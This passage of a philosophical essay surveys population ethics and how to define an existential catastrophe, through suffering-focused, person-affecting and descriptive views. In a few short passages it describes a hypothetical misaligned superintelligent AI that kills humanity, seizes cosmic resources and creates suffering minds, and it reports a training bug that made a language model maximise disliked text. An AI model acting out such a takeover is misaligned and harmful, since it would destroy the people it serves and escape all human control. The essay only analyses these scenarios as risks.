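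Authors also disagree about how much suffering makes an s-risk. Tobias Baumann, whom Knutsson quotes, requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Gloor requires an amount that is significant relative to the future suffering that people can expect and influence. Suppose a civilisation stays on Earth and runs computers that contain trillions of suffering minds. Baumann could call this an s-risk whatever happens elsewhere. Gloor's answer would depend on how likely the same thing is to happen around every star, because that would make the suffering on Earth insignificant by comparison.

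The table leaves out how likely each future is. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) describes several ways astronomical suffering could come about. A civilisation might use sentient programs as labour with as little concern as slaveholders had for the people they enslaved. A sadistic or vengeful ruler might gain control of powerful technology. Or animals on other planets might suffer as wild animals do here, with nobody willing to help them. His main precedent is factory farming. People killed about 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020.

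DiGiovanni concedes that there is no direct evidence for s-risks, that few agents would want to increase suffering for its own sake, and that the worst cases seem much less likely than human extinction. Gloor was also pessimistic about the best cases, guessing that a near-perfect settled universe was about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness. He said he would become more hopeful if, for instance, many countries banned factory farming.

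### What extinction would prevent

If humans died out, probably nobody from Earth would settle space and create suffering there. Gloor considers whether compassionate settlers might instead relieve suffering they found elsewhere, but the universe looks empty, so there may be little to relieve. He concludes that someone who cares mainly about suffering has more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

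Such a person need not welcome a pandemic or a nuclear war. Gloor guesses that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would have an 80 to 93% chance of merely delaying space settlement, because some people would survive and rebuild. Knutsson also thinks that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone and that killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. A delay of a few thousand years makes almost no difference when galaxies last for billions. The more important question is whether the second civilisation would be crueller than the first, and Gloor thinks this more likely than not.

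Preventing these catastrophes therefore has two opposite effects on expected suffering. In most cases, it prevents a rebuilt and perhaps harsher civilisation. In the other 7 to 20%, it allows a settlement that would otherwise never happen. If 80% of catastrophes only cause delay, the two effects cancel when the rebuilt civilisation would cause 25% more suffering than the present one. If 93% do, they cancel when it would cause about 7.5% more. Gloor does not make this calculation, but he tentatively judges that the second effect is larger, so preventing these catastrophes slightly increases expected suffering.

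These figures are Gloor's guesses from eight years ago. He wrote that he had not thought about the chance of recovery in much detail and had relied on conversations with people who had. The calculation gives little reason to support or oppose preventing a pandemic, because the sign of the result depends on whether a rebuilt civilisation would be 5% or 30% worse, which nobody can estimate. In any case, Gloor thinks suffering-focused people should not increase the risk of extinction, partly to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive.

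He treats artificial intelligence differently. A pandemic that killed everyone would end technological progress on Earth. A superintelligent AI with goals its makers never intended might kill everyone and then settle space to gather resources. It might create sentient programs to do its work, simulate the evolution of whole species for research, or fight other AIs that use suffering as a threat. In that case, human extinction would remove the people who might have objected but leave the risk of astronomical suffering. Both total utilitarians and suffering-focused thinkers may therefore want to prevent that kind of extinction.

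Gloor worried, though, that an AI that almost shares human values might be worse than one that is indifferent to them. If its makers wanted as many happy minds as possible but got the definition of happiness slightly wrong, it could fill galaxies with minds that suffer. He still thought work on aligning AI with human intentions was probably good on balance, and very good if researchers took care to avoid the worst failures.

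By 2023, DiGiovanni was more doubtful and thought such work was unlikely to reduce s-risks reliably, because it could also give a malevolent person control of a powerful system. He also cited a harmless near miss at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. He preferred research on preventing conflicts between AI systems, which he thought fewer people were working on.

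### The world-destruction objection

Many philosophers reject negative utilitarianism because it seems to imply that someone who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Smart imagined a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian with this weapon would have to use it, even if the world were a paradise where people felt only brief, occasional discomfort.

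Mogensen points out that the argument leaves out other animals. If only humans died, there might be more wild animals, and nobody would be left to help them. The objection works better if the weapon kills every sentient being, though even then life that can suffer might evolve again.

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, face a parallel problem. Suppose someone could kill all humans and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified people or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. A classical utilitarian would have to approve, even if everyone who died had lived in a paradise without suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson reported in 1984 that many of his colleagues had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of a similar argument about replacement. Knutsson observes that philosophers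 have barely mentioned that argument since then, though they still cite the objection to negative utilitarianism.

Classical and negative utilitarians can use the same defences. Both can say that in real life an attempt to kill everyone would hardly ever have the best results, since it would ruin any chance of cooperating with other people, and that a good person should develop a character that makes such acts unthinkable. Knutsson does not think the defence from character works for either side, because on either view the killing would still be right in the rare case where it had the best results.

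He believes negative utilitarians even have a slight advantage, because killing to prevent something worse resembles putting an injured animal out of its misery, which many people accept, while killing to make room for happier beings doesn't resemble anything they accept. The comparison is weak because the animal is spared its own agony, whereas most of the people the weapon would kill want to go on living.

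Knutsson concludes only that the objection gives no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts this about the common objections and has looked for new ones that apply only to the negative version. The Center replies that classical utilitarians face worse counterparts of the new objections too. None of this answers someone who rejects both theories because both could require mass murder.

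Another option is to add to the theory, as Matti Häyry does by combining the concern with suffering with autonomy and respect for people's preferences. The commentary *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* gives an unusual reason for this kind of reform. Knowing that some people seriously defend negative utilitarianism could distress others, which would give its defenders a reason to stop defending it. Adding autonomy rules out Smart's weapon, whose victims have not agreed to die, but not the childless pact, which everyone freely joins. Leaving aside the effects on animals, a negative utilitarian who accepts this reform could therefore still consider the end of humanity an improvement.

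### An argument from milder premises

People who find negative utilitarianism absurd may still accept premises that lead to something close to it. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) starts with the premise that some number of people living in lifelong agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of people whose lives are barely not worth living. Its second premise is that adding any number of happy people to a world makes it worse overall if enough people with such barely bad lives are added too. Mogensen expects many people to find both plausible. He also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the ranking is transitive, and that it does not depend on people unaffected by the choice.

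From the first premise, he derives that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as 1,000 barely bad ones. Then two would be at least as good as 2,000, and ten billion at least as good as ten trillion, which the first premise rules out. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000.

For any number of blissful lives, the second premise implies that some number of barely bad lives, perhaps a trillion, would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than that trillion, so adding one tortured person makes the world worse, no matter how many blissful people are added too. Since the future will almost certainly contain at least one such person, it seems it would be better if nobody else were ever born.

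Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. One could set the threshold for a tortured life so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. He also stresses that his argument only ranks outcomes as better or worse, and people may have duties to preserve humanity that are independent of that ranking.

Some readers may find the conclusion attractive because of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. A few citizens walk away when they learn of the child. Mogensen sympathises with them, but thinks he does so because the city wrongs the child by using it. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country, and that the city's happiness depends on the child's misery only because a rescue would destroy the city. In this case, he loses the intuition that the happiness is not worth the misery. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld considers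 a similar case and says he still has that intuition.

Denying that all populations can be ranked does little to avoid the conclusion. One tortured life might then not be enough to outweigh the happy ones, but ten billion still would be. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10^28. If each of them had more than a one in 10^18 chance of a tortured life, the expected number of tortured people would exceed ten billion.

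Giving up the first premise means accepting that ten billion people in lifelong agony would be better than a large enough number of people whose lives are barely not worth living. Total utilitarians already accept this, since the small deficits add up. Mogensen suggests that the argument is a reason to judge them less harshly for it.

The remaining option is to give up the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones could outweigh them. This matters for animals as well as future people. A cod may produce a million young, almost all of which die soon after hatching, and if such lives are slightly worse than nothing, their number could make the world bad overall. Someone who rejects the second premise can say the best human lives outweigh them all. She may still think that enough tortured lives would make a future worse than extinction.

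## Person-affecting views: the catastrophe is harm to particular people

Total utilitarians and negative utilitarians disagree about whether happiness can make up for suffering, but both add up what they care about without asking whose it is. People with person-affecting views think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so in their view anyone who calls an event a catastrophe has to say which people it was a catastrophe for.

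### Making people happy

*Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson, 1967) tries to answer a common objection to utilitarianism, that it obliges people to have as many happy children as they can. Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise sharply. The reason is that a city of extremely happy Martians is about to become part of the country. The average goes up, but no Fervian becomes any happier. Narveson thinks people make the same mistake when they say that having a happy child increases the general happiness. The child is not happier than before birth, since there was no earlier condition to compare. Six years later he summarized the point: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

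He did not extend this neutrality to miserable children. If a couple know that any child of theirs will have a painful inherited disease for life, he thinks they have a duty not to have one. He explains that if everyone has a duty to relieve suffering where it exists, a couple who have the sick child break that duty by creating suffering they could have prevented, while a couple who decline to have a happy child fail nobody. Similarly, people must keep the promises they make, but they have no duty to make as many as possible.

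Philosophers call this difference the Asymmetry. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), Frick defends a version in which people have a strong moral reason not to have a child whose life they can foresee will be worse than nothing, but no moral reason to have a child just because its life would be good.

Narveson's explanation may rule out too many births. Nearly every child will suffer at some point, and parents can foresee this and prevent it by not having the child. If the duty to prevent suffering covers every pain, almost every birth violates it, and Narveson's view ends up close to Benatar's. To avoid this, he has to limit the duty to lives that are miserable on the whole, but the logic of duties does not supply that limit. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks no attempt to defend the Asymmetry has succeeded. He concludes that people have about as much reason to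 bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones, which is close to the total view.

### Whose interests count

People who hold these views also disagree about who "someone" can be. On the narrowest version, only people alive now count. Suppose a man hides a bomb in a primary school and sets it to explode in fifteen years. None of the pupils it will kill has been born yet, so this version implies that the only objection is the harm to people already alive, such as the teachers and the grieving parents, which few people could accept.

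A broader version also counts everyone who will exist whatever the agent does. Hiding the bomb has hardly any effect on which children are born in the town, so the pupils count. But this group shrinks further into the future, because a large decision gradually changes who is born. If a decision shapes the world for the next thousand years, almost nobody born in the later centuries would have existed had the choice been different.

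### Killing everyone and dying out

On either version, killing everyone is among the worst things a person could do, because no act could have more victims. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley can therefore argue for large government spending against catastrophes without counting future generations. But a person-affecting thinker reverses Parfit's ranking of the gaps between peace and his two wars, because the gap between peace and the war that kills 99% is 99 times larger in deaths than the gap between that war and extinction.

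Torres, who shares this conclusion, calls such positions equivalence views, because they hold that the badness of extinction is just the badness of going extinct. The total view is one of what Torres calls further-loss views, which hold that being extinct is a separate source of badness. On a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the number of deaths, further-loss theorists think the line jumps upwards when the last person dies, while equivalence theorists think it stops rising. On equivalence views, ordinary words such as "death" and "suffering" are enough to describe any moral problem that extinction raises.

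An equivalence theorist has no objection to the childless pact if it is voluntary and comfortable. Narveson ends his paper by concluding that a universe with people in it would not be morally better than one without. He allows that most people would prefer a universe with people, but regards this as a matter of taste. He does recognise one possible duty to have children. If the existing population will suffer unless it grows, he thinks a society could perhaps require people to have children and punish those who refuse. He expected such cases to be exceedingly rare, but an ageing last generation with nobody to grow food or nurse the sick might well be one.

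Equivalence theorists can also disagree about a weapon that kills everyone instantly and painlessly. Epicurus held that death does not harm the person who dies, because by then there is nobody to harm. An Epicurean who cares only about harm would have to say that this weapon harms no one. Most people think death harms its victims by depriving them of the rest of their lives. Someone can hold this and still deny that never existing is a harm, because a woman who dies at thirty had a life that would have gone better with forty more years in it, while someone who never exists has no life that could have gone better.

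### Who could object to extinction?

Contractualists reach a similar verdict by a different route. According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that someone could reasonably reject, and the objection must concern what the principle would do to a person. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons to think extinction wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise people psychologically. She argues that contractualists can admit only the last two, because people who are never born cannot object to anything and civilisation is not a person. If a principle allowing extinction did nothing bad to living people against their will, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

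The reason about trauma may exclude more than it first seems to. Samuel Scheffler has argued that many things people now care about, such as the search for a cure for cancer, would lose much of their point if people knew that humanity was about to end. A pact that most people joined gladly could still ruin the working lives of a few who did not, and those few would have a complaint that does not depend on anyone unborn.

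Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, attack an assumption they find in both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to exist. If possible people did have claims, a contractualist would have to weigh them against the wishes of people who want no children. But the number of possible people is unlimited. Any couple with three children would be refusing a fourth, and a fifth, and it is hard to see which refusals they should regret.

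In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard look for victims among the dead instead. They think even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong earlier people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. As restated in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, their principle covers someone who makes a great sacrifice beyond the call of duty and reasonably expects it to enable another person to achieve a greater good. If people then fail to promote that good, they wrong the person who made the sacrifice. Finneron-Burns doubts that this yields a duty to prevent extinction.

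The argument suits a person-affecting thinker, since the forebears existed. It also explains why a pact that harms nobody living might still wrong someone. But people have died for empires and religions that their descendants abandoned, and few would say the descendants wronged them. And a nurse who died fighting smallpox has already benefited millions of people, whether or not anyone is alive in a thousand years. If the dead have a claim, it seems too weak to oblige unwilling people to have children.

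Mogensen notes that Frick is among the philosophers who think humanity itself is valuable and that people should conserve it, as they might conserve an old building or a language. This view lets Frick regret extinction while remaining neutral about creating happy people, but his regret then does not depend on anyone being worse off.

### Why a permanent bad regime is hard to condemn

In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasted Narveson's "person-affecting" principle with the impersonal principle that people ought simply to increase happiness. He then raised what is now called the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. Decisions that change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children therefore change who exists.

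Suppose a dictatorship permanently takes over the world. Its subjects are poor and frightened, but their lives are worth living, at a level of 3 on a scale where free people would have reached 8. The takeover seriously harms everyone alive at the time. But the regime moves people between cities, closes universities and drafts the young, so after a few generations nobody is alive who would have existed without it. These later subjects cannot say that the regime made them worse off, because without it they would not exist.

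On the narrow view, a dictatorship that lasts a century does about as much harm as one that lasts a million years, because in both cases the victims are the people alive at the takeover and some of their children and grandchildren. To a total utilitarian, the regime is a catastrophe because it is permanent. Someone who holds the narrow view can say that the takeover was terrible, but not that it was much worse for being irreversible.

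The Asymmetry changes the verdict if the subjects' lives are worse than nothing. Every miserable person then counts, including those who would not otherwise exist, so the longer the regime lasts, the worse it is. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can fear permanent misery, as suffering-focused thinkers do, but still has no objection to permanent mediocrity.

One reply is that a person can wrong others without making them worse off. A woman born into slavery, whose parents met only because slave traders had captured them both, would not exist without slavery. Even if her life is worth living, she plainly has a complaint against her owner, who violates her rights every day. The dictator's subjects have the same complaint against whoever rules them. This reply works well for oppression but less well for other permanent losses. If a society used up a resource and left its descendants permanently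 poorer, it might be hard to name a right that each descendant could claim against it.

### Wider versions

Others try to repair the view by widening what counts as worse for people. Parfit's wide principle treats being brought into existence with a good life as a benefit, though never existing would not have been a harm. On this principle, the dictatorship gives people smaller benefits than freedom would have. But the childless pact prevents an enormous number of benefits, and simply adding them up gives the total view's answer about extinction.

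A repair with fewer drawbacks is to compare people in the same position rather than the same individuals. Suppose ten billion people would live at 8 in a free world, and a different ten billion would live at 3 under the dictatorship. If we pair them off, each subject has 5 less than their counterpart. The shortfall is 50 billion in every generation, so permanence matters again. The pact still causes no shortfall, because under it no one exists to have less than a counterpart.

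This produces a strange result when a society can choose among all three futures. The free world and the pact involve no shortfall, but the dictatorship does, so dying out is better than the dictatorship, even though everyone in it is glad to be alive. If freedom becomes impossible, the dictatorship no longer involves a shortfall, and it is neither better nor worse than dying out. Whether people should prefer extinction to a mediocre future would therefore depend on whether a third option is available, even if nobody takes it.

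### Can adding people be neutral?

Broome (2005) calls Narveson's thought "the intuition of neutrality" and says he shares it, but he is also its best-known critic. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) examined whether average, relativist or critical-level utilitarianism could accommodate it. His argument against the intuition compares three worlds. In the first, a couple have no child. In the second, they have a child with a well-being of 1, and in the third, the same child has a well-being of 2. Everyone else is equally well off in all three. If adding a happy person is neutral, the second and third worlds are each as good as the first, so they must be equally good. But the third is plainly better than the second, because the child is better off and nobody is worse off.

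A defender can answer that "neutral" does not mean "equally good". The childless world might be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the others, much as someone might be unable to rank a career in law against one in music. This removes the contradiction but creates another problem. Suppose one person has a well-being of 5, and compare three worlds.

| World | Existing person | Added person |
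|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

World B is world A with a happy person added, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since it has the same people, a larger total and less inequality. If C were worse than A, B would be worse than A too, so C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that the existing person has been harmed and a supposedly neutral addition has been made. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because the addition cancels a real harm, which we wouldn't expect of something neutral.

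Greedy neutrality may also let person-affecting thinkers avoid the conclusion that humanity should die out. The Asymmetry seems to imply this conclusion, since any long future will contain some miserable people, and the happy ones add nothing to offset them. Mogensen argues in a working paper that the Asymmetry does not have this implication. If adding happy people makes two worlds hard to rank, rather than equally good, a future that contains both happy and miserable people may be neither better nor worse than extinction. But a person-affecting thinker who avoids the conclusion in this way also cannot say that it would be better for humanity to continue.

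Narrow views have a further difficulty with ranking. In the next example, everyone has a life worth living.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | does not exist |
| 2 | does not exist | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | does not exist | 2 |

Bob is the only person in both outcomes 1 and 2, and he does better in 2. Cal is the only person in both 2 and 3, and does better in 3. But Ann, who is in both 3 and 1, does better in 1. Each outcome is worse than another, so the ranking is circular.

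The best reply is to stop ranking outcomes and judge only choices. If all three outcomes are available, each leaves one person with 1 less than they could have had, so a decision-maker may pick any of them. This approach also handles Broome's three worlds. A couple may have no child, but if they have one, they should give it a well-being of 2 rather than 1. This seems right as advice to parents, but it is less helpful for defining catastrophe, because a catastrophe would no longer be a kind of outcome. Whether a future counted as a catastrophe could depend on whether a better alternative had been available for the people living in it.

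### The Asymmetry when nobody knows what will happen

Parents do not know whether their child will be happy. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a miserable life and a 99% chance of a good one. If the possible misery counts against having the child and the possible happiness never counts in favour, then no one should have children. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, reviews many such difficulties and proposes "supervenience principles". These reduce any choice under uncertainty to one without it, and any choice about a population to choices about single people. They give a way to add up across possibilities and people, while allowing different views about how much good lives count, if at all.

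Whether extinction is worse than carrying on depends heavily on those opinions. Suppose humanity's future has a 90% chance of containing 100 trillion happy people and a 10% chance of containing 100 trillion miserable ones. If happy lives never count, extinction is much better. Another view lets happy lives offset miserable ones but never make an outcome better than one with no people. If they can offset only lives in the same possible future, extinction is still better, because the miserable future contains no happy lives. Carrying on becomes permissible only if happiness in one possible future can offset misery in another. Even then, nobody has a duty to carry on for the sake of the people who would be born.

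### People who die waiting

Person-affecting views imply irreversible losses of their own. If researchers find a cure after a patient has died, nobody can give her the years she would have had. On the total view, other people's lives can make up for hers, so a short delay in finding the cure matters little, but on a person-affecting view no later success can make up for her loss.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this to AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still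 raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence extends life, and it would be 33% if remaining life expectancy rose only to 60 years.

Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in his basic model is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, or about nine years if it starts at 50%. If safety never improves, present people gain by launching immediately even at a 95% risk. But these results depend on how much people discount future years. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people who discount them at 3% annually should never launch if the risk is 50% and never falls.

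The basic model also probably overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom gives everyone a constant one in forty chance of dying each year, which yields the right average lifespan. But about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), fewer than one person in a hundred, because most deaths come in old age. With an initial risk of 50%, delaying a launch by ten years benefits present people at Bostrom's death rate only if the risk falls below about 37%. At the actual death rate, a fall to about 47% is enough.

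Person-affecting and total views differ greatly on how much delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction. If a ten-year delay deprived humanity of ten good years out of a billion, a total utilitarian would accept it to reduce a 50% risk of extinction by as little as five chances in a billion. Bostrom notes that his own 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint if they make extinction less likely. People who hold these views can therefore agree on every probability, and agree that killing everyone would be a catastrophe, but still disagree about a pause.

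Present people do not all have the same interests either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should usually want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death, and adjusting for this lengthens the best delays somewhat. He does not claim that his results support any particular policy, because a badly designed pause might move the work to less careful countries and real decisions involve much more than timing.

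Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds even this too lenient. He objects to leaving out future generations, but some of his criticism stays within the person-affecting view. Living people want more than long and pleasant lives. Many care what happens after they die, and extinction would frustrate those wishes whether or not the unborn have any claims. He suspects that most people would turn down a thousand-year lifespan if it came with even a 1% risk of everyone dying. Someone who counts only years of life can treat the launch like an operation on a dying patient, but such an operation requires the patient's consent. Haggstrom thinks a gamble like the launch also needs consent, if not from everyone then at least from a solid majority of the world's population.

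## Definitions of catastrophe that avoid value words

One way to handle the disagreement among the three views is to define catastrophe by what happens, so that people can tell whether an event qualifies without first agreeing on what is good. Greaves surveys definitions based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential, and finds that only those based on extinction avoid evaluative concepts altogether.

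### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves points out that humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and that this would not be a catastrophe if humans lasted as long as physics allows, so she adds the word "premature". She also refers to intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth instead of the human species, so that settlers on other planets and sufficiently similar successors count as survivors.

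The word "premature" is hard to define neutrally. If it means "earlier than physics allows", a civilisation that dies out contentedly after a billion years has suffered a catastrophe, because it might have lasted a trillion. If it means "too early", someone has to judge how long is long enough. "Intelligent" and "sentient" are descriptive words, but Greaves chose them because she thinks these qualities make human life especially important. Someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* itself, or about particular cultures, would have chosen other words. The definition's wording is nearly neutral, but the reasons for choosing it are not. The definition also applies equally to the childless pact and the engineered virus.

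Greaves rejects defining catastrophe as extinction because the definition excludes outcomes that worry people who study existential risk at least as much as extinction does. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to small groups of subsistence farmers whose descendants never rebuild. Extreme climate change might permanently lower the number of people Earth can support without hastening extinction.

### Extinction as a benchmark

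To include these cases, Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She assumes for simplicity that extinction would be enormously bad, and admits that otherwise the definition does not pick out very bad events.

A follower of Narveson might judge that humanity dying out through a pact to have no children is neither better nor worse than its survival. Any event that makes the world even slightly worse would then be worse than dying out. If an existential catastrophe is anything at least as bad as extinction, a broken ankle would be one.

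People who value happy lives can run into the same problem. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi consider the view that there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad. Suppose a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people alive at any one time is already close to that limit. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, and a future that used them all to produce suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the happy future is good. If the chance of such a future is greater than one in 10^22, humanity's survival is bad in expectation, so extinction no longer works as a benchmark for terrible outcomes.

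The obvious solution is to use a different benchmark. Greaves's example is someone who welcomes human extinction because of what people do to animals. That person could ignore the animals for this purpose and ask how much of the intrinsic value of human lives an event destroys. Greaves leaves the other cases open, since the right benchmark depends on why someone does not think extinction is very bad. A suffering-focused thinker might use all the suffering on Earth so far, and a person-affecting thinker might use the deaths of everyone now alive. These three people's definitions would then have the same form but pick out different events.

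The same difficulty arises in technical work. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives a formal definition for artificial agents that uses two reference values. The first, the baseline, is the value the world attains if nobody deploys the agent. The second reflects what would happen without the relevant human activity. An agent does harm if it brings the world below the baseline, and the harm is more catastrophic the further the world falls towards the second value. Someone who thinks the world would be better without that activity would put the second value above the baseline, so the scale would run in the wrong direction.

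### Lost value and lost expected value

Greaves first considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as what would be lost if everyone died painlessly today.

This definition depends on what actually happens, which leads to strange results. If someone helps a stranger across the road, the slight delay may change which people are born later, and one of them might found a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger would then have been an existential catastrophe. Requiring a catastrophe to contain its own damage, as the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 included the deaths it caused, would exclude this case. But it would also exclude the standard examples, extinction and permanent dictatorship, because most of the value lost through them lies in the centuries afterwards.

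Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value. Suppose E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if the event C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if everyone dies painlessly today. C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is the fraction that counts as "large". She suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

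The choice between these figures can determine whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Subjects of the permanent dictatorship have a well-being of 3, where free people would have had 8. If the population is the same size either way, a total utilitarian calculates that 62.5% of the value is lost. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Greaves thinks α should be somewhat arbitrary, because the ordinary concept is arbitrary in the same way.

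The formula doesn't require value to be a sum of well-being, so people with different views can insert their own values. On a narrow person-affecting view, the only loss from painless extinction is the rest of the lives of the eight billion people now alive, and other losses are compared with that. Parfit's example of a war that kills 99% of people therefore easily qualifies as a catastrophe even if the survivors recover, whereas on the total view it would not.

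The formula fails for a strict negative utilitarian. A painless end would prevent all future suffering, so E − E(X) is negative. If the future contains 100 units of suffering and α is 90%, the right-hand side is −90, and every event with a loss greater than −90 counts as a catastrophe. That includes an event with no effects, and even a medicine that prevents half of all future suffering, because its loss is −50.

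The formula also needs a rule for calculating E(C). Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that it is permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if they can overthrow it and 5 if they cannot. The expected value is 81. If they then discover the truth, it falls to 5. This loss of 76 is more than 90% of 81, so the discovery seems to be an existential catastrophe, even though it changed only what people knew. Greaves's solution is to calculate E(C) from what the event would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so on this approach the expected value stays at 81.

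Whether an event counts as a catastrophe still depends on whose evidence supplies the probabilities. An insider in the regime and a member of the resistance could share every value and still disagree because they have different evidence. Greaves accepts this, though she also considers using objective chances instead. President Kennedy had this kind of chance in mind when he put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. She finds objective chances less attractive because it is unclear which science, from chemistry to political theory, should supply them. Anyone who wrote the formula into a treaty would have to specify whose probabilities count.

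### Lost potential

Most writers define catastrophe in terms of potential rather than value or expected value. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" in *The Precipice* (2020). "Desirable" is a value word, but "potential" sounds more neutral, because people can often agree on what is possible without agreeing on what is good.

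On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves shows that this reading counts too few events as catastrophes, using a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and there is only about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it before humans die out. The best possible future is still possible, so in this sense humanity has lost no potential. Yet if freedom is worth 100 and the dictatorship 5, the expected value has fallen from 100 to just under 6. Hardly anything would destroy potential in this sense. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom.

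To rule out such remote possibilities, one has to consider how probable each future is, which leads back to expected value. Ord also considers reading "potential" as the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can. But many of the worst outcomes are bad because people would not act well, and assuming the best behaviour leaves the lasting dictatorship out of the calculation. Greaves concludes that the most useful meaning of "potential" is just expected value, and that saying so is less confusing.

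### Does the loss have to be permanent?

Bostrom's definition requires permanence, and Ord intends his to as well. A definition based only on expected value does not, and Greaves illustrates the consequence with a case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In this century, a powerful sadist creates more people than are expected to live after 2200 and tortures them all their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal.

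The episode of torture qualifies because it can cause as large a loss of expected value as extinction. Greaves thinks one might want to exclude it, because the dangers people actually face lower well-being throughout the future. She therefore prefers to define a catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She admits that "permanent" has two meanings here. The torture permanently reduces the total value of the period from the 2020s onwards, but it does not reduce the value of the period from 2200 onwards. Her definition excludes the episode only if "permanent" means that the loss continues into the later period.

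"Permanent" is not a value word, but requiring permanence favours some moral views over others. A suffering-focused thinker would probably regard the sadist's century as one of the worst events imaginable, and would find it odd to deny that it was an existential catastrophe just because things were fine afterwards. The sadist's eventual death did not make the victims' lives any less ruined. Greaves acknowledges that when people replace evaluative language with a description, they use their own moral and factual beliefs to pick one that fits the important cases. Other people may think the description misses some of those cases.

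### Moving the disagreement

Greaves reports that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible reason is that scientists often avoid explicit value judgments, so they might discuss the subject more readily under such a definition. Another concerns discussion among people with different values. With a descriptive definition, they agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, if they are bad at all. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves is not persuaded by either reason, and thinks neither kind of definition is clearly better for discussion.

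A descriptive definition does help people who want to know the same fact. A total utilitarian and a strict negative utilitarian could jointly fund a study of how likely humanity is to die out by 2100. Both would want an accurate answer, even though the negative utilitarian might not share the total utilitarian's hope for a low number. Greaves similarly suggests that scientific researchers could use the evaluative concept to choose what to study, then analyse particular events in less evaluative terms.

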